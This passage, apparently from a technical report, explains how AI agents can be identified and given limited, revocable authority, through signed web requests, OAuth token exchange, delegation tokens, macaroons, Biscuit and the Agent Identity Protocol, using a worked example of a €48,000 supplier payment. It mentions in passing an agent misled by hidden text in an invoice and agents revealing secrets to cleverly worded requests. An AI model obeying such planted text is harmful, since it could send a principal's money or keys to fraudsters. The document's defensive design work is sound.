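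Meunier and Major recommend that agents sign the method and path when they want a signature to apply to fewer requests, but an agent that signs only the host still complies with the draft. They don't require a body digest either. Most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory digest would force every agent to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. That choice is reasonable for search engines, but a website that accepts payments should be stricter. It can refuse a request and ask for a signature that covers more of it.

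The recommended maximum lifetime for a signature is 24 hours, which is a long time for a payment. A shorter lifetime reduces the risk but makes legitimate requests more likely to fail when the two computers' clocks differ.

Even a signature over the whole request doesn't stop the thief from sending an exact copy, which would pay Harlow Castings €48,000 a second time. The usual defence is a nonce, a value that the agent includes in one signature and never uses again. The website records each nonce and rejects any it has seen before. A large website may run on many servers, which must share this record and check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive at the same moment could both be accepted. Meunier and Major let each website decide whether to check for reused nonces.

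### What the finance website learns

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key for a public key in assistant.example's directory signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that a signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol does not authenticate human users or define how one party delegates authority to another.

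Suppose the finance officer already knows that assistant.example belongs to a reputable AI company. The signature then shows whose software sent the request, but not whether the customer behind it is Dana or a fraudster, because their agents may sign with the same key. This is partly deliberate. A key for each person would help websites track people, so the draft favours keys that represent a company, a role or a product. The finance officer, however, needs to know which customer the agent is serving.

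Even when several parties sign a request, their signatures do not show who authorised whom. Dana's assistant might use a browser that another company runs in the cloud. Both can sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the assistant's. This shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the assistant's signature, but not that the assistant had authorised the browser to act for it.

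A fraudster can also use Web Bot Auth as designed, by registering dana-assistant.example, publishing a key there and signing every request. If the address gets a bad reputation, they can abandon it and register another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them from one visit to the next, and it works well for that. An operator can change its keys without losing its reputation, because websites recognise it by its address, not its key.

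If a thief steals an operator's private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but websites may accept the thief's signatures until their stored copies of the directory expire. In the draft's example directory, that takes up to a day. Websites must keep these copies when the directory is offline, since an outage would otherwise block all the operator's genuine agents.

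Some engineers doubt that websites should identify agents at all. At the November 2025 meeting, Alissa Cooper suggested that identity was a poor proxy for good behaviour. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer group whose bot checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices. He also feared that Web Bot Auth would give well-funded companies preferential access.

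*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes an alternative that would let websites admit wanted traffic and limit its volume without linking a request to a particular sender. This would suit the consumer group much better, but it would not help a finance officer, who can't approve a payment without knowing who is asking.

### Identifying a running program

Companies already use another method, the open standard SPIFFE, to identify their own software. It gives each running program, or "workload", a name. Dana's assistant might be spiffe://manufacturer.example/payment-assistant if the manufacturer ran it on its own computers. In a typical setup, the company's identity server checks details such as which machine the program is on and which software package it came from. It then issues a short-lived certificate, often valid for only hours, that connects the name to a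 key. The IETF is working on similar credentials, which IETF notes from July 2026 describe as certificates or signed tokens that bind a key to a workload.

SPIFFE has an advantage over a bare Web Bot Auth signature because the company checks the program before giving it a name, so a criminal on another computer can't obtain the payment assistant's certificate just by asking for it. But the name is useful only to those who trust the manufacturer's identity server. The finance department's own payment system would trust that server, while a supplier would first need an arrangement with the manufacturer.

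The check also provides little information about what the program is doing. An assistant misled by hidden text in an invoice keeps its certificate, because the same program is still running on the same machine.

### Agent Cards

Agents from different companies may have no such arrangement. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has each agent publish an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of what it can do and how to reach it. The publisher can sign the card, though the protocol does not require it. According to a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, software first puts the card's contents into a standard order and removes differences in spacing, so that the same card always produces the same hash. The recipient then checks the signature with a public key, which the card identifies by name and web address.

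A signature protects the card from alteration, but it doesn't show that the publisher's claims are true. A fraudster can write a card for "Dana Ruiz's payment assistant", sign it and include the web address of their own public key, and the signature will pass. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the software company API7, advises recipients to decide in advance which signers they accept and what to do when a signer withdraws a key or card.

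A card may also be wrong even if its publisher is honest. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's safety document. If a signed ID had linked to that document, the link would have been authentic but the document would have been out of date.

A genuine card also doesn't prove who is presenting it. Cards are meant for others to read, so an impersonator can copy the one that belongs to Dana's real assistant. The recipient still needs proof that the agent on the other end of the connection is the one the card describes.

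### Registries

The recipient of a signed request or signed card must still decide which signers to trust. A registry can help by listing known agents. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a simple registry format, a text file of web addresses. Each address leads to an agent's keys or to a card with details such as the agent's name, contact, purpose and expected number of requests. Anyone can run a registry, even from a folder on the code-sharing site GitHub.

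The draft, dated 27 October 2026, describes how to publish and read the list, but not what a registry's keeper should check before adding an agent. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may submit someone else's details. They also tell recipients to treat everything on the card about an agent's purpose and conduct as the agent's own claim.

If a keeper lists dana-assistant.example by mistake, every website that relies on the registry inherits the error until the keeper removes the entry and the website fetches the new list. Chan and colleagues worried that an attacker's agent might pose as someone else's to send spam or break into computers, and that the innocent owner might lack the expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. They advised investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

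### "Know your agent" and the vLEI

"Know your agent" schemes, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out on new clients, involve more checking. They follow no single standard, so a recipient has to ask what a particular scheme has verified. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) argues that many efforts identify only a device or an individual credential, when a bank or supplier needs to know on whose authority the agent acts. GLEIF is promoting its own credential, but the gap is real, as the example of the two customers of one AI company shows.

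GLEIF oversees the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an international code that identifies an organisation. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a digital credential version of this code. According to GLEIF's *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)*, software can use it to check an organisation's identity and the roles of the people who act for it. GLEIF authorises issuers to vouch for companies, which can then vouch for their officers.

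GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out how an issuer should enrol a company:

1. The issuer checks the identity of the person arranging the credential and confirms that they have authority to sign for the company.
2. That person appoints representatives, preferably at least three if the company has enough suitable staff.
3. The issuer, or a contractor, checks each representative's identity. It can accept some government digital IDs, such as Singapore's SingPass.
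4. In a live video meeting, the issuer's employee checks each representative against their identity credential and sends a fresh challenge message. Each representative signs it, which shows that they control their private key.
5. One employee of the issuer creates and signs the company's credential, and a second approves and signs it. At least two representatives must then sign as well, unless the company has only one.

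GLEIF forbids video filters and avatars during the meeting, so a chief executive could not send an AI likeness to enrol. A fraudster with a deepfake would ignore the rule, and the issuer's employee would have to spot the fake. The finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call failed to spot one. But the fraudster would also need to pass the identity checks and, in most companies, impersonate or recruit a second representative, so enrolment is considerably harder to fake than a new web address.

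If the issuer still accepts an impostor as the manufacturer's representative, the impostor can produce signatures that pass every check. GLEIF publishes each reported credential on the company's LEI page, so the real manufacturer might spot one that it never requested. GLEIF also monitors issuers' technical records for credentials that they failed to report. Neither measure assesses how well the employee in the video meeting did their job.

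Once someone discovers the error, the issuer can revoke the credential. If the issuer is the problem, GLEIF can revoke the issuer's own credential. Recipients must then reject every company credential that depends on it, but only after a grace period of 90 days. The delay gives honest companies time to find another issuer, but a fraudulent credential could also remain usable during that time unless someone revokes it individually.

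A correctly enrolled company can still be dishonest. GLEIF states that a valid vLEI does not guarantee that the organisation is trustworthy or safe to do business with. A criminal who sets up a real company could presumably get a vLEI, although the company's representatives would have to identify themselves first.

So far, the vLEI covers organisations and people. In its working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (GLEIF, 2026), GLEIF doubts that the industry will soon agree on a universal identity for agents, because an agent combines several pieces of software and keeps changing. It suggests concentrating on who controls an agent and what they allow it to do. Chan and colleagues take almost the opposite approach, emphasising individual sessions. A link to a company helps the finance officer decide whether to listen to an assistant at all. If an assistant goes wrong, its session ID helps an operator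 stop that one alone.

GLEIF proposes an Agent Mandate Credential to supply that link. Dana would hold a vLEI credential for her role as chief executive, then issue the new credential to her assistant. A recipient could trace the assistant's authority back through Dana to the manufacturer. GLEIF has not yet defined the credential's exact format or a standard way for payment companies to check it. GLEIF says a related system called Agent-Anchor, which binds an organisation's credentials to an automated agent, is still a prototype.

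## Credentials that show whom an agent acts for

A signed web request can identify the company behind Dana's assistant, but the finance officer also needs to know that the assistant acts for Dana. A credential can show this, and it should do so without treating Dana and the assistant as the same person. Computer scientists worked out how to express that distinction decades before AI assistants existed.

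### "Speaks for"

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, built a theory around a relation they called "speaks for". They use "principal" for any source of a request, including a person, a machine or an encryption key. A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if we can treat every statement by A as a statement by B:

If A ⇒ B, and A says s, then B says s.

In a simple case, the staff directory lists a signing key as Dana's, so the finance officer can treat a payment request signed with that key as Dana's own.

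Dana could let her assistant speak for her in the same way, since the theory allows anyone to authorise another to speak for them. But the relation covers every statement, so if the assistant asked to pay €480,000 to a stranger or submitted a letter of resignation, either would count as coming from Dana. Lampson and colleagues mention weaker versions that cover only certain statements, such as requests to read one file. These would limit the damage, but the finance department would still treat Dana as the person making each request.

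They therefore define a new principal for delegation, "B for A", which means B acting on A's behalf. "Assistant for Dana" is distinct from both Dana and the assistant alone, so the finance department can list it separately in its payment rules.

| Source of the request | Payments the finance department accepts |
|---|---|
| Dana | Any that company rules let her approve |
| Assistant for Dana | Up to €50,000, to approved suppliers |
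| Assistant for the sales director | Travel costs up to €2,000 |
| Assistant alone | None |

Dana must grant the assistant the right to act as "assistant for Dana", and the assistant must accept it. The assistant must then quote Dana in each request to show whose authority it is using. Otherwise, an assistant that also works for the sales director might book his flights on Dana's authority by mistake.

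Quoting Dana doesn't prove that she asked for anything because, as Lampson and colleagues point out, whoever quotes someone could be mistaken or lying. The finance officer relies on Dana's earlier grant but has only the assistant's word that she wants this particular payment.

In their system a delegation lasted about 30 minutes, after which the agent had to ask for a new one. If Dana discovered that her assistant was misbehaving, she could refuse to renew the delegation and the assistant would soon lose its authority. The short limit is awkward for an assistant that works overnight. The researchers suggested that an always-available program could renew delegations for a user who had logged out, but had not worked out the details.

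### OAuth in five steps

OAuth is the usual way to let one program use a person's account with another. Dana's assistant could use it to reach the company's payment system as follows:

1. The assistant sends Dana's browser to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Dana logs in to that server and approves the list. The assistant never sees her password.
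3. The server gives the assistant an access token, which has a scope and an expiry time.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request it sends to the payment system.
5. The payment system checks the token, then accepts or refuses the request.

Giving the assistant its own token is much better than sharing a login, because the company can cancel the token without changing Dana's password. But most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Their scopes also tend to be broad. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a normal scope covers a type of action, such as transferring money, without fixing the amount or the payee. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add those details, but according to the paper, each payment would then need its own approval.

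*Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that OAuth scopes limit the application and do not define the user's own authority. If Dana needs a second signature for payments above €100,000, the payment system has to get that rule from somewhere other than the scope.

### Naming the assistant as well as Dana

An OAuth token can identify Dana without mentioning the assistant. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation, in which the recipient cannot tell the agent from the user. Impersonation in this sense need not involve fraud, since Dana may have agreed to it.

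The standard lets an agent exchange the tokens it has for a new one. Dana's assistant sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which represents Dana, and an "actor token", which represents the assistant. The assistant can also specify where it will use the new token. The server validates both tokens and may check Dana's token for an entry called `may_act`, which lists who is allowed to act for her.

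If the assistant sends only Dana's token, the result can only be impersonation:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://finance.example",
  "exp": 1796382000,
  "scope": "payments",
  "sub": "dana.ruiz"
}
```

If it sends both, the server can issue a token that names both:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://finance.example",
  "exp": 1796382000,
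  "scope": "payments",
  "sub": "dana.ruiz",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-assistant" }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time, 11:00 UTC on 4 December 2026. The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the agent is using. The actor, `act`, is the agent using it. (An `act` entry can also contain earlier agents in a chain.)

With the first token, the payment system would have to apply Dana's own limits and record that Dana made the payment. With the second, it can apply the assistant's lower limit and record both names. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that companies often log an agent's actions as if the user had performed them. An investigator then cannot tell whether the user or the agent took a particular action.

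*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, compares impersonation to giving a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code. The report counts an arrangement as delegation only if the owner can revoke it separately and trace its use to the person who received it.

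The `act` entry is the authorisation server's statement, so Dana may never have seen it. The server can also leave it out, even when the assistant sends both tokens. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one. If the company cancels Dana's original token, the assistant's new token may keep working until it expires, unless someone has built a way to pass on the cancellation.

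Systems also differ in how they record the agent. McGuinness (2026) notes in the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards give no consistent way to represent the actor across token types. According to *AI Identity* (2026), unmodified OAuth leaves agents either replaying the user's own token or using permanent keys with far too much access.

### Three linked tokens

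In token exchange, the server certifies the delegation, but South and colleagues propose that the user sign it personally. Their design uses OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles logins. A service called an OpenID Provider checks the user's identity and issues a token confirming it. Google runs one, and many companies have their own.

Dana first logs in to the provider, then registers her assistant there. An AI company could register the assistant automatically when it creates it. Finally, Dana signs a delegation token. The assistant then has three tokens to present.

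| Token | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID Provider | Dana's identity, as in an everyday login |
| Agent-ID token | The OpenID Provider | The assistant's identifier, and optionally its capabilities, limitations and documentation |
| Delegation token | Dana | References to the other two tokens, what the assistant may do, when the authority ends and how to check whether Dana has revoked it |

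The references in the delegation token link it to specific ID tokens. South and colleagues suggest using a hash of each ID token as the reference. If a fraudster presents a genuine agent-ID token for his own agent with a stolen copy of Dana's delegation token, the hash of his agent's token won't match the one that Dana signed.

An impersonator could still copy all three of the assistant's tokens, so the assistant must also sign each request with its own private key. In the example below, the agent-ID token contains the matching public key.

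A practical drawback of hashes is that each one matches only one issued token. Providers often issue ID tokens that expire quickly, and a replacement has a different hash. A delegation meant to last for months would need to refer to something more stable, such as an account number.

Dana's delegation token lasts for one working day. This is a readable version with illustrative field names and only the start of each hash and signature:

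```
{
  "token_id": "d-4471",
  "issued_by": "dana.ruiz",
  "user_id_token_hash": "b71c...",
  "agent_id_token_hash": "e09a...",
  "for_use_at": "https://finance.example",
  "valid_from": "2026-12-04 08:00 UTC",
  "expires": "2026-12-04 18:00 UTC",
  "check_revocation_at": "https://login.manufacturer.example/revoked",
  "scope": {
    "action": "pay_invoice",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "max_per_payment": 50000,
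    "suppliers": "finance_department_approved_list"
  },
  "signature": "Zk3f..."
}
```

### Checking the €48,000 request

At 10:00 on 4 December, the assistant asks the payment system to send €48,000 to Harlow Castings, the new supplier. It attaches the three tokens and signs the whole request. The payment system then makes six checks:

1. Did issuers that the finance department trusts create the tokens? The two ID tokens come from the manufacturer's own login service, and the delegation token comes from Dana. Pass.
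2. Are the signatures valid? The login service's public key fits both ID tokens, Dana's fits the delegation token and the assistant's fits the request. Pass.
3. Do the references match? The payment system hashes the two ID tokens and gets the values in the delegation token. The user's ID token also names the same Dana Ruiz who signed the delegation. Pass.
4. Are the tokens current, and meant for this recipient? None has expired, and the delegation token is for use at finance.example. Pass.
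5. Has Dana revoked the delegation? The payment system looks up d-4471 at the revocation address and finds no cancellation. Pass.
6. Does the scope cover the request? Paying an invoice is an allowed action, the currency is right and €48,000 is below the limit. But Harlow Castings is not on the approved list. Fail.

The system refuses the payment, although the first five checks found a current delegation from the real Dana to her real assistant.

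If Dana does want the payment, signing a broader token may not help. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a grant as part of the user's own authority, within limits set by the organisation. If company rules also prevent Dana from paying unapproved suppliers, she can't authorise her assistant to pay them.

The second check requires Dana's public key. An ordinary ID token doesn't normally contain a signing key for the user, so the payment system has to get hers from somewhere else, such as the staff directory. Few chief executives will want to look after a private key, so in practice software would probably sign for Dana when she clicks a button. If a stolen password is enough to reach that button, a thief can register his own agent and issue it a valid delegation.

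The payment system also needs a rule for when the revocation address is offline. Lampson and colleagues recommend that a failure should never allow access that the system ought to have blocked, even if this means blocking some legitimate access. This seems right for a €48,000 payment, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a fraudulent one.

If the token refers to the finance department's list instead of containing the suppliers' names, the department can remove a supplier and the change takes effect at once. But anyone who can edit the list can also extend the assistant's authority without changing the token or needing Dana's signature.

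### Wallets and central providers

The three-token design relies on a central provider. The main alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed set of claims that its holder keeps and presents when needed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles. An issuer makes the claims, a holder stores them, typically in a digital wallet, and a verifier checks them. GLEIF's proposed chain of credentials, from the manufacturer to Dana to her assistant, follows the same pattern.

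South and colleagues see privacy as a major advantage of this approach. An OpenID Provider takes part in every login, so it can record which services Dana's assistant uses. If her employer runs the provider, it might notice that the assistant has been contacting recruiters. The provider can give each service a different pseudonym for Dana, which makes it harder for the services to link their records of her, but the provider still knows who she is.

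With verifiable credentials, Dana can show a supplier that she is an authorised officer without revealing her date of birth or home address. She still has to tell the supplier which company she represents, so the credentials protect her privacy less in a payment than in, say, an age check.

Revocation is easier with a central provider, which can refuse to renew a token and tell recipients when it has cancelled one. An issuer can't remove a credential from someone's wallet, so it has to publish a record of the cancellation, and the recipient has to check it.

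Some designs let recipients check a delegation offline. *HDP* (2026) describes a signed delegation record that works this way, whereas token exchange needs a running authorisation server. Offline checking helps during an outage, but a recipient who is offline can't find out that Dana cancelled the delegation an hour ago. Short expiry times limit this problem but require frequent renewals.

How easy these credentials are to use depends largely on whether the assistant stays inside one company. OpenID Connect has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting where they work. Developers would have to rebuild much of that for verifiable credentials. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival system, still recommends OAuth for a person using services within one organisation. When an assistant works across organisations, each organisation needs its own authorisation server and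 a prior agreement to accept the other's tokens. Users may also have to log in to one service after another, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email program.

| | Central provider | Wallet-held credential |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The provider can see which services the agent uses | The holder can reveal only the necessary claims, without involving the issuer |
| Revocation | The provider can stop renewals and report cancellations | The issuer publishes cancellations, and the recipient must look them up |
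| Ease of use | Mature software, and simple within one company | Easier to carry between companies, but with more to build |

Ramil and colleagues go further and argue that central identifiers suit agents poorly, because people can copy or retire agents in moments, across platforms that don't trust each other and share no registrar. That may be true of an open market full of trading bots, but the finance department at Dana's company already trusts the company's login service, so the central provider is probably the better choice for an internal payment request. A wallet becomes more attractive when her assistant has to convince a supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer.

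The company could also combine the two by putting a verifiable credential inside the agent-ID token, as South and colleagues suggest. Recipients with ordinary login software could then use the token, and others could read the extra detail in the credential.

With either method, keeping private keys away from the AI model is safer. Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models can protect a secret from a cleverly worded request to reveal it. *AI Identity* describes a vault that keeps the credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. A misled agent could still make bad requests through the vault, but it couldn't give the key to a fraudster.

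### Turning Dana's words into rules

The sixth check worked because the token contained exact limits. Dana probably expressed them more loosely: "You can pay our approved suppliers, up to €50,000." A person would know roughly what she meant, but payment software needs several details that her instruction leaves out.

| Dana's words | What the rule has to settle | What a bad rule could allow |
|---|---|---|
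| "You" | Which agent, with which key | Any program that calls itself Dana's assistant could pay |
| "can pay" | Which bank account the money may go to | The assistant could send an approved supplier's money to a fraudster's account |
| "our approved suppliers" | Whose list, and who may change it | The assistant could add a supplier and then pay it |
| "up to €50,000" | Each payment, each day or in total | Ten payments of €48,000 could leave in one day |
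| No end date | When the permission ends | The assistant could continue to pay after Dana leaves |

The sample token settles some of these points, but it still allows ten payments of €48,000 to approved suppliers and doesn't mention bank accounts. A daily limit would require both an extra line in the token and a running total kept by the payment system, because the token stays the same however often the assistant uses it.

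Permissions that are sensible separately can also be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read documents and send email. Its token contains no rule against using both permissions to send confidential data outside the company. Similarly, Dana's assistant might reasonably be allowed to update supplier records and pay invoices, but it shouldn't be able to approve a supplier and pay it an hour later.

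One approach is to leave the rules in plain English and let an AI model interpret them for each request. South and colleagues think this is too unreliable to be the only protection, because phrases like "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. They propose having a model translate the instructions into formal rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. They also advise concentrating on resources, such as files and accounts, because these are easier to list than tasks. For example, software can enforce "pay only approved suppliers" by checking a list, but "pay only invoices that we really owe" requires someone to find out whether the goods arrived.

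Translating written permissions into code can easily lose part of their meaning. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a language model to turn 372 written permissions into Rego, a language for access rules that software can enforce. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the results passed all the checks. When the same model was used in a longer process that first identified the parts of each permission and later tested the code, 50.3% passed.

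Their checks covered coding style as well as meaning, so many of the failures may have been harmless, but others would have been serious. With the single prompt, 62.5% of the rules meant to forbid something were wrong. The ownership condition was lost from 60% of the rules that should have depended on who owned a record. The researchers also warn that a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" can end up applying to any nurse.

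Results can be much better on a narrower task. Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, tested vague requests like "I need access to our GitLab" (a tool for managing software code), where the right answer depends on who is asking and which GitLab server their department uses. The best models reached 96.9% accuracy on small networks, but some fell below 20% as the networks grew. When the researchers gave the models only the relevant part of the network, accuracy on larger networks rose to as much as 98.7%. At that rate, about 13 in every 1,000 permissions would still be wrong, so their design has the owners of the affected systems approve each change.

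Suppose the translation of Dana's instruction drops the word "approved", so her token allows payments of up to €50,000 to any supplier. Dana signs it, the assistant requests €48,000 for Harlow Castings, and all six checks pass. The signature protects the rule in the token from being changed, even when that rule is wrong.

Dana therefore needs to understand the rule before she signs. Most chief executives won't read code, and South and colleagues warn that reviewers can miss subtle errors, especially in long rules. One remedy is to have a model translate the finished rule back into plain language and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports a test with 120 deliberately broadened rules, such as one that covered a whole patient record when the original mentioned a single item. The method caught 109 of them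 and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct rules. It seems well suited to catching a missing "approved", since "any supplier" would stand out in a one-line summary.

Even a correct limit can allow more than the user asked for. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 spending cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user has told it to pay $100. In their system, PAuth, the service that receives a request also receives the user's original task and works out what the request should be. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, and Citi provides a signed balance of $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but stops a payment of $101 and asks the user about it.

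PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the researchers' own benchmark and blocked all 634 improper requests. But the researchers assumed that the user's instructions were unambiguous. Each service also needs a language model that can interpret those instructions correctly. PAuth does not replace an organisation's own rules. If Dana told her assistant to pay Harlow Castings exactly €48,000, the request would match her task, and the finance department would still need its approved list to stop the payment.

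## Passing authority from one agent to another and taking it back

Dana's assistant may pass some jobs to other agents. Suppose it needs steel brackets and asks the company's purchasing agent to buy them for no more than €5,000. The purchasing agent hires a delivery agent run by a logistics company and lets it spend up to €400 on transport. The delivery agent then asks a haulier on the approved list to collect the brackets for €350 and bill the manufacturer.

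Three agents now stand between Dana and the haulier. Before sending a lorry, the haulier's booking system needs to check that:

- the authority began with someone who can commit the manufacturer's money;
- each agent that passed authority on held it at the time;
- no agent passed on more than it had, a rule known as attenuation;
- none of the handovers has expired, and nobody has cancelled one;
- the sender is the delivery agent and not someone with a copy of its credentials.

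A single-step token that names only Dana and the delivery agent leaves most of this out. The haulier can't see the €5,000 limit, so it can't tell whether the delivery agent's €400 falls within it. If the logistics company issued the token, the haulier has to rely on a contractor's claim about what the manufacturer will pay. And if someone later discovers that hidden text misled the purchasing agent, the haulier can't identify which bookings came through that agent.

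The haulier doesn't have to know every agent in the chain. Bucci and colleagues say responsibility follows the same path as permission. If a booking goes wrong, the manufacturer turns to whoever it delegated to, who turns to the next delegate. They add that an AI agent can never be the responsible party, so each link has to lead to a person or company.

### Nested actor entries

OAuth token exchange has a way to record the whole chain. Jones and colleagues allow one `act` entry to contain another, so the haulier might receive this:

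```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://haulier.example",
  "exp": 1796382000,
  "scope": "book_delivery",
  "sub": "dana.ruiz",
  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "payment-assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent using the token now, and the most deeply nested one identifies the agent that acted first. The standard requires recipients to base access decisions only on the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the haulier may log the purchasing agent's name but must not accept or refuse the booking because of it. The nested entries hold only identities, so they cannot record the purchasing agent's €5,000 limit.

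This caution is sensible because the agents do not sign their own steps. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that a validly signed token can therefore carry a history that never happened.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. In its "declared" chains, the authorisation server vouches for the path. In "verified" chains, each agent also signs its own step, and a running hash ties that step to the earlier ones. Either kind can show a recipient the full path, part of it or only the current agent. The manufacturer might prefer not to tell a haulier how its purchasing works, but a haulier that accepts only bookings from the purchasing department needs to see that part of the path.

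The proposal is an individual draft, and *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that nobody had deployed a standard for verifying chains of several agents. Even a verified chain doesn't show that the request is sensible.

### Macaroons

With token exchange, an agent has to ask a server for each narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without asking a server. The credential uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short value. Anyone with the key can recalculate the value, but nobody can work out the key from the value.

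The service that will later receive the request creates the macaroon. It chooses a secret key K and an identifier, then calculates the first signature. Each restriction c produces a new signature, with the previous one as the key:

```
s(0)   = HMAC(K, id)
s(i+1) = HMAC(s(i), c)
```

If the manufacturer's payment system issued a macaroon to Dana's assistant, the chain could grow as follows.

| Who adds to it | What they add | New signature |
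|---|---|---|
| Payment system | Identifier "m-208" | s0 = HMAC(K, "m-208") |
| Payment system | "amount ≤ 50000" | s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount ≤ 50000") |
| Dana's assistant | "amount ≤ 5000" | s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount ≤ 5000") |
| Purchasing agent | "amount ≤ 400" | s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount ≤ 400") |

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the restrictions and only the latest signature. The delivery agent therefore receives s3 but not s2. It can add a restriction, such as "today only", by calculating HMAC(s3, "today only").

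To remove the €400 limit, the receiving agent would need s2, the correct signature for the shorter list, which it can't recover from s3. If it deletes the limit and leaves s3 in place, the payment system will calculate s2 from the remaining restrictions and refuse the request because s2 doesn't match s3. Adding "amount ≤ 20000" doesn't help either, because the payment system requires every restriction to hold.

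But the purchasing agent still has s2. If it gives s2 to the delivery agent, the delivery agent can remove the €400 limit. The macaroon also doesn't show who added each restriction unless the agents write their names into it.

To check a macaroon, the payment system looks up K, recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the signature it received. It then tests each restriction against the request. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post on the cloud company Fly.io's website, shows the signature check in nine lines of Python, but says people talk about macaroons more than they implement them.

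The haulier can't do this check itself, because anyone who has K can also create a macaroon with no limits. It would have to send the macaroon to the manufacturer's payment system and wait for an answer.

### Biscuit

Biscuit, an open-source project at the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the shared secret with public keys. One of its designers told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that the team liked macaroons but wanted verification to work without the secret.

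A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its private key and includes the public key of a new, temporary key pair. The token carries the matching private key, which lets its holder sign one more block. That block contains the public key of another temporary pair, and the holder passes on the token with only the newest private key.

Removing the last block would require the private key that the previous holder used to sign it, which the software should have destroyed. A holder can also seal the token. According to the documentation on Hackage, a library of Haskell software, this replaces the private key with a final signature, so nobody can add more blocks.

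The haulier can check all of this with the manufacturer's public key, without holding a secret or contacting the payment system. A basic Biscuit still records the limits but not who passed them on.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP*, from March 2026, adds names to the chain. If an agent acts directly for a principal, its Agent Identity Protocol uses a short signed token. For longer chains it uses Biscuit, and each agent signs the block in which it delegates. The brackets order might look like this:

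```
Block 0  Authority   Dana authorises her assistant: goods and transport
                     from approved suppliers, up to €50,000,
                     at most 3 further delegations
Block 1  Delegation  Assistant to purchasing agent: brackets and
                     their transport, up to €5,000
Block 2  Delegation  Purchasing agent to delivery agent: transport
                     of the brackets, up to €400
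Block 3  Completion  Delivery agent: brackets delivered, cost €350
```

A permanent agent can publish its public key on its operator's website. A temporary agent can use its public key as its name, so nobody has to register an agent that exists for only a few minutes. Every delegation must state its purpose. The completion block is only the delivery agent's own report unless the purchasing agent or an outside checker also signs it.

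The protocol specifies where the token goes in different kinds of request. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way for agents to use tools such as databases and booking systems. An agent using MCP sends the token in a web header with every tool call. An agent using A2A attaches the token to the task it gives another agent. The receiving agent's Agent Card can show its AIP identity. The paper cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication.

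The checks add little delay. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, one agent delegated a task to another. Creating, extending and checking the token took an average of 2.35 milliseconds, out of 2.75 seconds for the whole task. Adding the token to an MCP call took about 0.2 milliseconds. Each delegation made the token 340 to 380 bytes longer. Everything ran on one computer, so these figures leave out delays between companies, such as the time to fetch another company's public key.

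The protocol also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, six types tried 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six types: widening the scope, using an expired token, altering the token and signing with the wrong key. It did not stop delegating too many times or leaving the purpose blank.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because each attack broke a rule that the software explicitly checks, so repeating the attacks added little. A misled agent can also write a plausible purpose. The protocol is not claimed to stop an agent from misusing permissions it really has.

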